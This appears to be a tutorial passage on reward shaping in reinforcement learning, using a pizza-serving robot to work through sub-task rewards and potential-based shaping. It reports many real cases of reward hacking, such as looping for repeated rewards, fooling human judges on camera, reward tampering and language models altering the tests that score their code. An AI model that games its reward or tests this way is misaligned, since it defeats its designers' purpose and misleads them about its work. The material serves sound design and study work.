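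Mu and colleagues' alternative, DrS, learns a dense reward from simple markers that show which stage the task has reached. For the cabinet, the designer writes two yes-or-no tests, which check whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough. The task's own test for success adds a third, which checks whether the door has stopped moving. This takes seven lines of code and one parameter.

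The stage number could serve as a reward by itself, but it would be 0 for any robot that had not yet grasped the handle, whether its hand was near or far away. DrS fills this gap by training a classifier for each stage. The classifier for stage *k* learns to distinguish runs that went beyond that stage from runs that did not. If the robot's hand is close to the handle more often in runs that went on to grasp it, the classifier gives that position a higher score. The reward is:

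reward = *k* + ⅓ × tanh(score from the classifier for stage *k*)

The function tanh turns any score into a number between −1 and 1. Rewards in stage 1 therefore lie between 0.67 and 1.33, and rewards in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33, so a later stage always has a higher reward than an earlier one. The pizza robot would need a modified version. A reward of about 4 for every step with a cut pizza would lead it to delay serving, as the extra 0.2 per step did.

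Mu and colleagues learned rewards from one set of objects and then used them to train new agents on different objects. The number of objects increased from 74 to about 1,600 in a pick-and-place task, from 10 to 50 for taps, and from 4 to 6 for cabinet doors. The learned rewards worked better than using the stage number alone as the reward in all three tasks. They matched the hand-written rewards for picking up objects and turning taps, but not for opening cabinets.

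The exact definition of a stage mattered little. The results were similar whether an object counted as "placed" within 2.5, 5 or 10 centimetres of its target. The number of stages mattered more. In the pick-and-place task, training was slower with two stages than with three, and it failed with one.

DrS probably saves less work than the seven lines of code suggest. The experiments also used 100 to 200 demonstrations per task from agents that had already been trained. Demonstrations are optional, but these results do not show how well the method works without them. On a real robot, the markers may require extra equipment, such as touch sensors to detect a grasp.

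### Other ways to reach the first reward

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the main obstacles to efficient learning, and compares twelve families of methods that change or supplement the reward during training. A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and change where the agent starts or what it observes.

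*Easier starting tasks* bring the agent closer to the reward. The pizza robot could begin with a cut pizza in front of it and discover how to serve it in about 20 episodes. Once it served reliably, the designer could start it with a whole pizza and the cutter in its hand, and then work backwards to the oven. The robot would make all five discoveries in about 100 episodes, as with sub-task rewards, but it would receive only the task reward, leaving no extra rewards to exploit. This is the best choice when the designer can easily set up the intermediate situations, as in most simulators. Those situations need to resemble the ones the robot will create for itself. If a person always places the pizza in the middle of the board, the robot may not learn to cut one that it has left near the edge.

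*Demonstrations* show the agent a complete route to the reward. They are preferable when an expert can do the task with the same body or a similar one, especially when how the task is done matters as well as the result, as in the helicopter stunts. But a few demonstrations cover only a few situations. Mu and colleagues also tested a reward learned from demonstrations alone, without further trials by the agent. Agents trained on it never succeeded in any of the three tasks, because they could easily exploit the reward's errors.

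*Bonuses for novelty* reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations or, as with the bird, for taking actions it has not taken recently. They require the least knowledge of the task, so they suit problems where the designer doesn't know which steps lead to the goal. They work best when there are not too many situations to explore and mistakes do little harm, as in a maze or a video game. In a kitchen, the agent could keep earning bonuses by dropping pizzas in new ways or breaking plates.

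The pizza robot's five steps are known and necessary, so its designer has little reason to use novelty bonuses. In simulation, easier starting tasks are worth trying first because they leave the reward unchanged. On a real robot, someone would have to reset the kitchen to the right stage before every run, so sub-task rewards may take less work if sensors can detect each step reliably.

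## Predicting how sub-task rewards will be exploited

The pizza robot receives a sub-task reward whenever its sensors report a certain event, such as the pizza leaving the oven. The designer hopes that only a robot on its way to serving a pizza will cause that event, but other behaviour may cause it too. Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when an agent earns high reward without achieving the designer's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 60 examples. Many look absurd, but a designer can predict some of the best-known ones by doing arithmetic before training starts.

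### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 each time it takes the pizza out of the oven, as well as 10 for serving it. It can also put the pizza back and take it out again, and each such loop uses two time steps. In an episode of 100 steps without discounting, it could do any of the following:

| Behaviour | Times the pizza leaves the oven | Reward for serving | Return |
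|---|---|---|---|
| Serve at once, at step 8 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Loop throughout | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Loop, take the pizza out for the last time at step 93, and serve at step 100 | 47 | 10 | 57 |

The best policy still serves a pizza every time, so a designer who only counted served pizzas would miss the problem.

A smaller bonus does not remove the loop. With a bonus of 0.01, looping before serving earns 10.47, compared with 10.01 for serving at once. If the bonus is above 3.33, the robot does better by never serving at all, because it has to give up three collections to serve.

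Discounting can remove the loop, because every loop delays the reward for serving. With no time limit and γ = 0.95, a robot that loops forever collects a bonus *b* at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives a return of:

*b* + 0.95²*b* + 0.95⁴*b* + … = *b*/(1 − 0.95²) = 10.26*b*

Serving at once has a return of *b* + 10 × 0.95⁷, or *b* + 6.98. Looping is therefore better when 9.26*b* is more than 6.98, so when *b* is above about 0.75. Above that value the robot never serves, because it faces the same choice after every loop and has no deadline. With γ = 0.99, delay reduces the value of rewards less, and a bonus of 0.19 is enough.

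In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). The goal was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

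Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Riding a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer on one half and 60 metres further away on the other, so each lap earns about 60. After 17 laps the agent has earned more than the 1,000 it would get for distance on a direct ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv and Alstrøm added that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle, so the agent could keep earning reward with little risk of falling.

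Parr (2024) tells the story differently in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides. There, the designer adds a reward for balancing, which builds up until it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall. This loop would need a different repair. A penalty for riding away from the goal corrects the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm described, but it would not stop an agent from collecting a balancing reward indefinitely.

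Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a short track. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so taking one after the other gives a total of 1. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent can repeat these two steps until its total reward exceeds the reward for reaching the goal.

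Parr's slides recommend a test that catches all of these loops. Without discounting, the added rewards should sum to zero around any route that returns to its starting point. In the kitchen, a reward of 1 for taking the pizza out passes only if putting it back gives a reward of −1. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) extended this idea to discounted rewards by basing the added reward on changes in a potential, a number that estimates progress.

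Ng and colleagues also describe a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as it could, and never tried to score. If a touch earned 0.01, a goal earned 1, and the robot managed five touches a second, 20 seconds of vibrating would earn as much reward as a goal.

Limiting the total reward for a sub-task avoids this. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters the programs with the best scores. They scored each game on a list that ran from getting near the ball, through kicking it, up to scoring and winning, and scaled the list so that each item outweighed all the less important ones combined. Getting near the ball counted for at most about a thousandth of a point,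 and kicking for about a hundredth, so once a team had learned to score, a player could gain very little by staying near the ball. The team finished mid-table at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, but the result doesn't show how much the scaling helped because there was no comparison team with different scoring. The method also requires each item to have a maximum, because even a tiny reward per touch can add up to more than a goal if the number of touches is unlimited.

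An exploitable loop can also come from a scoring system that the designer did not create. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. Counting each target only once would have limited the reward available in the lagoon to the value of three targets.

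Such loops are common in video games. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites three Atari games, Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which agents repeated a poor route for a small recurring reward. It also cites an agent that learned Pong from a reward model and kept the rally going instead of winning the point.

More recent rewards for riding a bicycle are harder to exploit by riding in circles. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot is given a target forward speed and turning rate, and its reward is highest when it matches both. Riding in a circle when the command is to go straight lowers the reward at every step. The robot also gets a constant reward for continuing to ride, which is reasonable when riding is the task but would be risky if the robot had a destination to reach.

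### Meeting the measure in the wrong way

Even an agent that collects a reward only once may not do what the designer intended. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), a simulated arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. During reward design, the agent learned to flip the brick over because the researchers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

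Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. This face rests on the table when the brick is upright and is on top when the brick is upside down, so the agent could raise it by flipping the brick instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Even then, the agent could meet both conditions while the gripper is holding the brick in place.

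In the kitchen, the designer might put a scale under the board and reward the robot when the scale registers the weight of a pizza. The robot could get this reward by leaning on the board. The designer can find such problems in advance by working out the easiest way to produce each sensor's rewarded reading. If that is easier than doing the sub-task, the reward needs another condition, such as a camera check that the pizza is on the board and the gripper is not touching it.

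Agents can also exploit rewards that come from human judges. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A second camera angle would have exposed this particular trick.

Other agents exploit the designer's assumptions about how the environment works. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. Its designer had assumed that the simulator's physics would not allow this. Designers can also make wrong assumptions about the real world, for example that the software controlling a city's traffic has no security flaws.

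An agent might even change the reward directly, which Krakovna and colleagues call *reward tampering*. The pizza robot's reward comes from a computer outside the agent, but if the robot could reach that computer and alter the count of served pizzas, its reward would no longer depend on how many it had served. The designer can't rule this out by arithmetic, and has to keep the sensors and the count beyond the robot's reach.

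### Rewarding a method the task does not need

Suppose some pizzas arrive already sliced, and the designer has added a bonus for cutting. Without discounting, any bonus makes it worthwhile to cut a sliced pizza again. With discounting, the bonus must be large enough to make up for serving later. With γ = 0.95, a robot that skips the cutter and serves at step 5 has a return of 8.15. If it cuts at step 7 and serves at step 8, the reward for serving adds only 6.98 to the return, so cutting again gives a higher return only if the bonus is above about 1.58.

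The designer could instead give the bonus once, when the pizza on the board is in slices, regardless of who cut it. The robot would then have no reason to cut a pizza that is already sliced, though it might still need a reason not to damage the pizza.

*Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to encourage a four-legged robot to use its feet without requiring it. The largest reward is for stopping the ball, and a smaller one is for getting a foot close to it, so the robot can still earn a good reward by blocking the ball with its trunk. The rewards apply only when the ball is near, and the robot gets one save per episode, so it gains no reward by moving about before the shot.

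A designer can sometimes leave out the reward for a sub-task that seems essential. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), robots that saw the pitch only through their own cameras learned to search for the ball without a reward for finding it. They needed to find the ball to score, so the soccer reward was enough. A separate reward for seeing the ball might have led a robot to stand and watch it.

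Unexpected behaviour can be desirable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and was pivotal in the game. They place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and note that there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. The designer has to judge whether the result serves the purpose. A reward for playing in the usual way would have discouraged move 37.

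### Stopping early and avoiding risky sub-tasks

Popov and colleagues' arm also sometimes held the brick without stacking it. At each time step, their final reward gives the arm 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it above the table, and 1 for having stacked it. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. To stack the brick, the arm has to lose the reward for holding it before it gets the reward for stacking.

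Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If we ignore discounting and the time needed to stack, continuing to hold the brick earns 25, stacking it earns 100, and a failed attempt earns nothing, so trying to stack is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. A skilled arm should try, but one that is still learning may get more reward by holding the brick, in which case it will get little practice at stacking.

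The researchers found that rewards for reaching and grasping produced an arm that grasped the brick but made no further progress. It learned the full task once they added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. The reward for approaching the second brick raises the reward for holding from 0.25 to as much as 0.5 per step. An arm hovering over the second brick therefore gains from trying to stack, rather than continuing to hold, only if it would succeed more than 50% of the time, up from 25%. But an attempt from directly above the second brick is also much more likely to succeed. The finished policies stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

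The reward for grasping also led the arm to sometimes hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The pizza robot could similarly fold the pizza in half to get it out of the oven. To find such problems, a designer can ask whether every situation that earns a sub-task reward is a good starting point for the next sub-task.

Rewards for staying in a state are especially likely to make an agent stop there. The soccer robot that Haarnoja and colleagues trained at first learned to get up and then stood still in that safe position. If the designer instead rewards each sub-task only once, waiting earns nothing more, but the agent may still stop if attempting the next sub-task could reduce its total reward.

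Suppose the pizza robot gets 2 for each of the first four sub-tasks, once per episode, and 10 for serving, with a penalty of 25 for dropping the pizza while carrying it to the customer. A robot that drops four pizzas in ten can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25 = −4 from trying to serve. It does better to leave the cut pizza on the board and keep the 8 it already has. Serving becomes worthwhile only when the robot drops fewer than 29% of pizzas, and it may never become that reliable if it stops trying. If the same risk applied to taking the pizza out of the oven, the robot might not even start.

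The designer should therefore calculate the return from doing nothing and compare it with the return a beginner could expect from trying. Andre and Teller penalised any player that did not turn and run forward at least once in a game. This ruled out complete inactivity, but a single turn and a single run were enough to avoid the penalty. In Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game clock kept running, and so earned a high reward without playing.

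### Whether more capable agents exploit rewards more

Some exploits take skill, such as steering the boat around the lagoon in time with the targets. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a worse one would miss, so rewards need to be more accurate as algorithms improve.

Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine deliberately faulty rewards. They trained agents on each faulty reward, called the proxy, and measured the agents' performance with the true reward it replaced. They mainly compared neural networks of different sizes, the largest of which had roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

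| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
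| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin treatment | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is a motorway merge, where the agent controls some of the cars and the true aim is to shorten commutes. When the proxy reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road so that the other cars could drive faster. For example, if 20 cars all travel at 20 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 20. If one car stays still and the other 19 travel at 22, the average rises to 20.9, even though the stationary car never completes its commute.

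Factors other than size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training at first improved both the proxy and the true reward, but the true reward later fell. In the traffic task, finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have been enough to predict exploitation. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated across runs, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Training weakened the correlation because it moved agents towards situations where the two rewards differ.

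In the experiment, greater capability sometimes turned a tolerable reward into a harmful one, but in four of the nine cases the true reward did not fall with network size. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to avoid shooting flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Two of the five harmful cases are also debatable. The larger epidemic models imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They count as worse only because the true reward also penalises the political damage from acting before the public can see the danger. The larger insulin models reduced health risks but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, a patient loses money if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units, though some patients would gladly pay the extra.

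Later theory helps explain the mixed results. In 2022 Joar Skalse and three co-authors considered every possible policy, including those that act at random. They proved that improving one reward can lower another unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any faulty proxy can therefore be exploited. A limited agent may be unable to find the exploit or carry it out, and a more capable one may find a good policy first.

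*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses what happens when training optimises more strongly for a reward learned from people's preferences. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the training data. Suppose a camera's score for a pizza is half the quality of the cutting and half the shine of the cheese. A well-cut pizza rated 0.9 for cutting and 0.3 for shine scores 0.6. A badly cut one covered in oil, rated 0.3 for cutting and 1 for shine, scores 0.65. If no pizza in the training data had oil on it, the score might have predicted quality well until the robot learned to pour oil. The paper includes a simple case like this, where training lowers the true rate of acceptable results even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

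Language models have since exploited rewards in ways that need far more skill than riding in circles, such as altering the tests that score their code. But a simple exploit can appear as soon as an agent gains one new ability. If the pizza robot's gripper is too clumsy to put a pizza back in the oven, a reward of 1 for taking it out works as intended, and the robot serves at step 8 for a return of 11. With a better gripper and the same reward, the robot can earn 57 by repeatedly putting the pizza back and taking it out, then serving it at step 100.

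## Writing sub-task rewards that keep the intended behaviour best

The designer could stop the pizza robot's loop by penalising it for putting a pizza back, but would then have to find every other loop as well. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of added reward that makes all such loops worthless. The designer gives each state a *potential*, written Φ, which estimates how far the task has progressed. At every step, the robot receives its task reward plus:

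γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*. The robot gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves to a lower one. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward doesn't change the optimal policies for any choice of potential, so even a bad estimate of progress can't make a wrong policy optimal.

### Why the added rewards cancel out

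Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to a final state s_N. With the usual discounting, the added rewards contribute this much to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the two terms for every other state along the way. Only the two ends are left:

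γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, this is −Φ(s₀). The robot can't influence that amount, because the starting state comes before its first action. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which doesn't affect their ranking. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards 0 if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits.

The argument applies to imperfect policies too. As Klassen points out, a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

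### Potentials for the pizza robot

Suppose the potential is 2 for each completed sub-task and 0 once the episode has ended, and γ is 0.95. The fastest run then earns these rewards:

| Time step | What the robot does | Potential before and after | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the pizza out | 0, 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 and 3 | Carries it to the board | 2, 2 | −0.1 each |
| 4 | Sets it on the board | 2, 4 | 1.8 |
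| 5 | Reaches for the cutter | 4, 4 | −0.2 |
| 6 | Picks up the cutter | 4, 6 | 1.7 |
| 7 | Cuts the pizza | 6, 8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | Serves it | 8, 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

After discounting, these add up to 6.98, the same as the return from the task reward alone (10 × 0.95⁷). The shaping has moved part of the reward to earlier steps, where an untrained agent can find it.

Putting the pizza back in the oven gives a reward of 0.95 × 0 − 2 = −2. This comes one step after the reward of 1.9, so it is discounted to 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9, and the agent gains nothing from the loop.

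The small penalty for waiting is also needed. Without it, the robot could gain by taking the pizza out and holding it for a while before putting it back, because discounting would shrink the penalty for putting it back. If the robot puts the pizza back 20 steps after taking it out, that penalty of 2 counts as only 0.72. The waiting penalties of 0.1 for each step in between add up to 1.18 after discounting, which cancels the rest of the 1.9 reward for taking the pizza out (1.9 − 1.18 − 0.72 = 0). The waiting penalty rises with the potential, so it is 0.4 per step once the pizza is cut.

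### Why other added rewards are not always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is still harmless.) Added rewards that don't come from a potential can favour one route over another by an amount that doesn't cancel out, say 1. In an environment where the task reward favours the other route by 0.5, the added reward would make the worse route optimal.

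For example, a designer might leave out γ and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), while still discounting the return. Waiting then gives a reward of 0 and serving gives 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot still serves the pizza. But if the task reward were 7 instead of 10, serving would give −1, and with no time limit the robot would get a higher return by holding the cut pizza forever. With γ included, holding it forever gives −0.4 per step, or −8 in total after discounting, so serving is better even at −1.

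Other added rewards can therefore be safe in a particular kitchen, but the designer has to check them against how that kitchen works. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this check generally depends on the probabilities of moving from one state to another. With potential-based shaping, the designer doesn't need to know these probabilities.

### Endings and time limits

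The cancellation leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the run ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, the first with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the second with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first ending contributes 100 + 10γ to the last step's reward and the second contributes 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 at both endings removes the problem.

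The same rule applies when an episode ends in failure. If the robot drops a cut pizza and this ends the episode, the potential should fall from 8 to 0, which cancels all the reward the robot received for the four completed sub-tasks.

A time limit also ends the episode, which is easy to overlook because the robot may be in an ordinary state when time runs out. Suppose there is no discounting and the designer leaves the potential at 8 when the limit arrives. A robot that holds the cut pizza until then keeps 8, while one that tries to serve it ends with 10 if it succeeds or 0 if it drops the pizza. Holding the pizza is therefore better for the robot if it would drop more than one pizza in five. If the potential is 0 at the time limit, holding the pizza earns 0, so trying to serve it is always worthwhile.

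The state should also include the time remaining. Otherwise, the robot can't predict whether waiting with a cut pizza will give a reward of −0.4, as it does on most steps, or −8, as it does on the last one.

Without discounting, the potential at the end doesn't have to be 0, as long as it is the same for every ending. Klassen repairs the short bicycle track this way, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track and 9 at the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −4, so the pair adds up to −2, as it did before the designer added anything. With discounting, a shared potential above 0 would favour endings that come sooner, so 0 is the safe choice.

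Designers can also change the potential during training. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee still holds if they use the same version of the potential when the robot enters a state and when it leaves that state. Many learning programs store steps and reuse them later. If such a program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel.

### Choosing the potential

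The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. The task reward and the added reward then sum to zero on average for a correct action, and to a negative number on average for a mistake, so the robot is penalised for mistakes immediately. But a designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the robot, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of them.

Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such estimates. In their first grid, the agent had to reach the opposite corner and lost 1 for each step. Its moves went the right way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so each step brought it about 0.8 squares closer. They therefore estimated a square's value as minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They tried using this estimate as the potential, and also tried half of it.

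In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five sub-tasks. The potential was:

Φ = −*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5)/5

Here *n* is the number of sub-tasks completed and *t* is a rough estimate of the number of steps in the whole task. The 0.5 accounts for an agent with two flags being, on average, about halfway to the third. If *t* is 40, the potential is −36 at the start, −28 with one flag, −20 with two, −12 with three and −4 with all four. Because this task has no discounting, collecting a flag gives an extra reward of 8 on top of the usual step penalty.

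This formula does not use the flags' positions, yet agents learned faster with it than without shaping. They learned faster still with a finer estimate of the remaining steps. The pizza designer could build a potential in the same way by timing each of the five sub-tasks once.

### The link with initial estimates

Sutton and Barto advised giving a chess program knowledge through its initial value estimates instead of through rewards for captures. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing those estimates.

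The proof concerns learners that keep an estimate, called a *Q-value*, for each action in each state. One learner receives shaping rewards and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives only the task reward, but starts with every estimate equal to the state's potential. After each step, a learner moves its estimate for the action it took a fraction of the way toward the reward plus γ times its best estimate in the next state.

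When the pizza leaves the oven, the first learner's difference is 1.9 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 and the second's is 0 + 0.95 × 2 − 0, which are both 1.9. If they wait with the pizza out, the differences are −0.1 + 0 − 0 and 0 + 0.95 × 2 − 2, which are both −0.1. The two learners make identical corrections as long as they have identical experiences.

The two learners' estimates still differ by Φ, which is the same for every action in a given state. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the gaps between actions' estimates, so the learners also behave alike. A bad potential therefore does no permanent harm to a learner that keeps exploring, because it acts as a bad first guess that experience corrects.

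In a small task, the designer can therefore set the initial estimates instead of changing the reward. Setting the initial estimate for each situation is hard with a neural network, so adding the shaping reward is often easier. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence does not hold for every learning rule or for neural networks in general.

Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. Because of the equivalence, a potential that is too low can cause the same delay.

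### What a learner reaches in limited time

The theorem implies that potential-based shaping does not correct faults in the task reward. If the robot gets 10 for a ragged pizza, shaping will not teach it to cut neatly. With the earlier penalty of 25 for a dropped pizza, serving is worthwhile only if the robot drops fewer than 29% of them, and shaping does not change that threshold.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner will find an optimal policy before the training budget runs out. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, agents were trained to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the ideal potential, under which every correct move earned 0 and every mistake earned less. Agents whose value estimates started at 0 learned the route quickly, but those whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. An initial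 estimate of 1 makes every untried action look better than the correct one, so the agent has to try them all. With an initial estimate of −1, the agent may settle on whichever action it tries first.

Small steps forward can also get a negative reward. Suppose the pizza designer makes the potential rise smoothly as the cutter moves through the pizza. With γ = 0.95, a step that raises the potential from 6 to 6.2 gets a reward of 0.95 × 6.2 − 6 = −0.11. This is better than the −0.3 for standing still, but a learner whose estimates start at 0 will at first treat both as bad. A step from 6 has to raise the potential by more than about 0.32 to get a positive reward.

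The designer can change these signs by adding the same number to every potential except the one at the end. If the designer lowered the pizza potentials by 8 in this way, the robot would earn 0.1 for waiting with the cutter in its hand instead of losing 0.3. The optimal policies would be the same, but the agent might learn much better or worse. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some of these shifts led to faster learning than no shaping at all, while others left the agent with almost no success.

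Time limits also caused trouble in some grid experiments, where a shift made the potentials so negative that ending a run in any way brought a large positive reward. Some agents then kept returning to the square where an earlier run had timed out. According to the theorem, unlimited training would correct this, but those agents did not recover within 250,000 steps.

### A test on a running humanoid

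Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids and other small problems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried it on a simulated humanoid that learned to run by controlling ten leg joints. The basic reward was for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falling. They compared three versions:

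- the basic reward alone;
- the basic reward plus ordinary shaping, which paid the robot at each step for being upright, keeping its body at a height of 0.6 metres and holding its legs symmetrically;
- the basic reward plus the same three measures used as potentials, which paid the robot for improving on them.

They trained each version ten times and scored all of them on the basic reward. All three reached similar scores within about half an hour. Potential-based shaping was slightly faster, finished slightly higher and varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone. Robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inwards, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

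The larger difference appeared when the researchers multiplied the weights on the shaping terms by factors from 0.1 to 10. Potential-based shaping worked across most of this range. With ordinary shaping and a high weight, the robot increased its reward from the shaping terms at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright did the most damage, because a runner's body naturally sways and leans into turns. Even at the normal weights, ordinary shaping held the body at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly what the designers had guessed. With potential-based shaping, the robot ran at 0.639 metres and received a higher basic reward.

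This is useful evidence about tuning, but it doesn't test the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping reward. They found that training was unstable when they included it, although the learner still used a discount factor of 0.99. They acknowledge that leaving it out gives up the guarantee. Their results support rewarding improvement instead of rewarding being in a good state, at least on this robot, and a designer can make that change in one line of code.

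### Simpler ways to limit sub-task rewards

Designers often use simpler rules. Suppose each of the pizza robot's first four sub-tasks pays 2, serving pays 10, and there is no discounting. These are the returns from four ways of spending an episode of 100 steps:

| Rule for the sub-task rewards | Serve at step 8 | Cut the pizza, then stop | Loop at the oven throughout | Loop, then serve at step 100 |
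|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every time | 18 | 8 | 100 | 110 |
| Pay once per episode | 18 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Charge 2 for undoing a sub-task | 18 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Pay every time, but only if the robot serves | 18 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Potential-based shaping | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Rewarding a sub-task only once per episode stops the robot from getting more reward by repeating it. The robot may still avoid a risky last step, or cut a pizza that is already sliced.

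*Penalising the undoing* of a sub-task removes the incentive to do and undo it repeatedly when there is no discounting. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 2 followed one step later by a penalty of 2 leaves a net gain of 0.1, and the gain grows if the robot waits before putting the pizza back. The designer also has to recognise every way of undoing a sub-task. A robot that throws a cut pizza in the bin and takes out a new one has undone three or four sub-tasks without putting anything back in the oven.

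*Withholding the rewards* until the task succeeds means that the robot gains nothing from a failed run. Designers also use this rule for language models that carry out tasks on the web. The robot can still repeat a sub-task to collect more reward in a successful run, so the designer should also give each reward only once. The greater drawback is that an untrained robot receives nothing until it first serves a pizza, which is the problem sub-task rewards were meant to solve. The rule is more useful once the robot succeeds fairly often and the designer wants to distinguish good runs from barely adequate ones.

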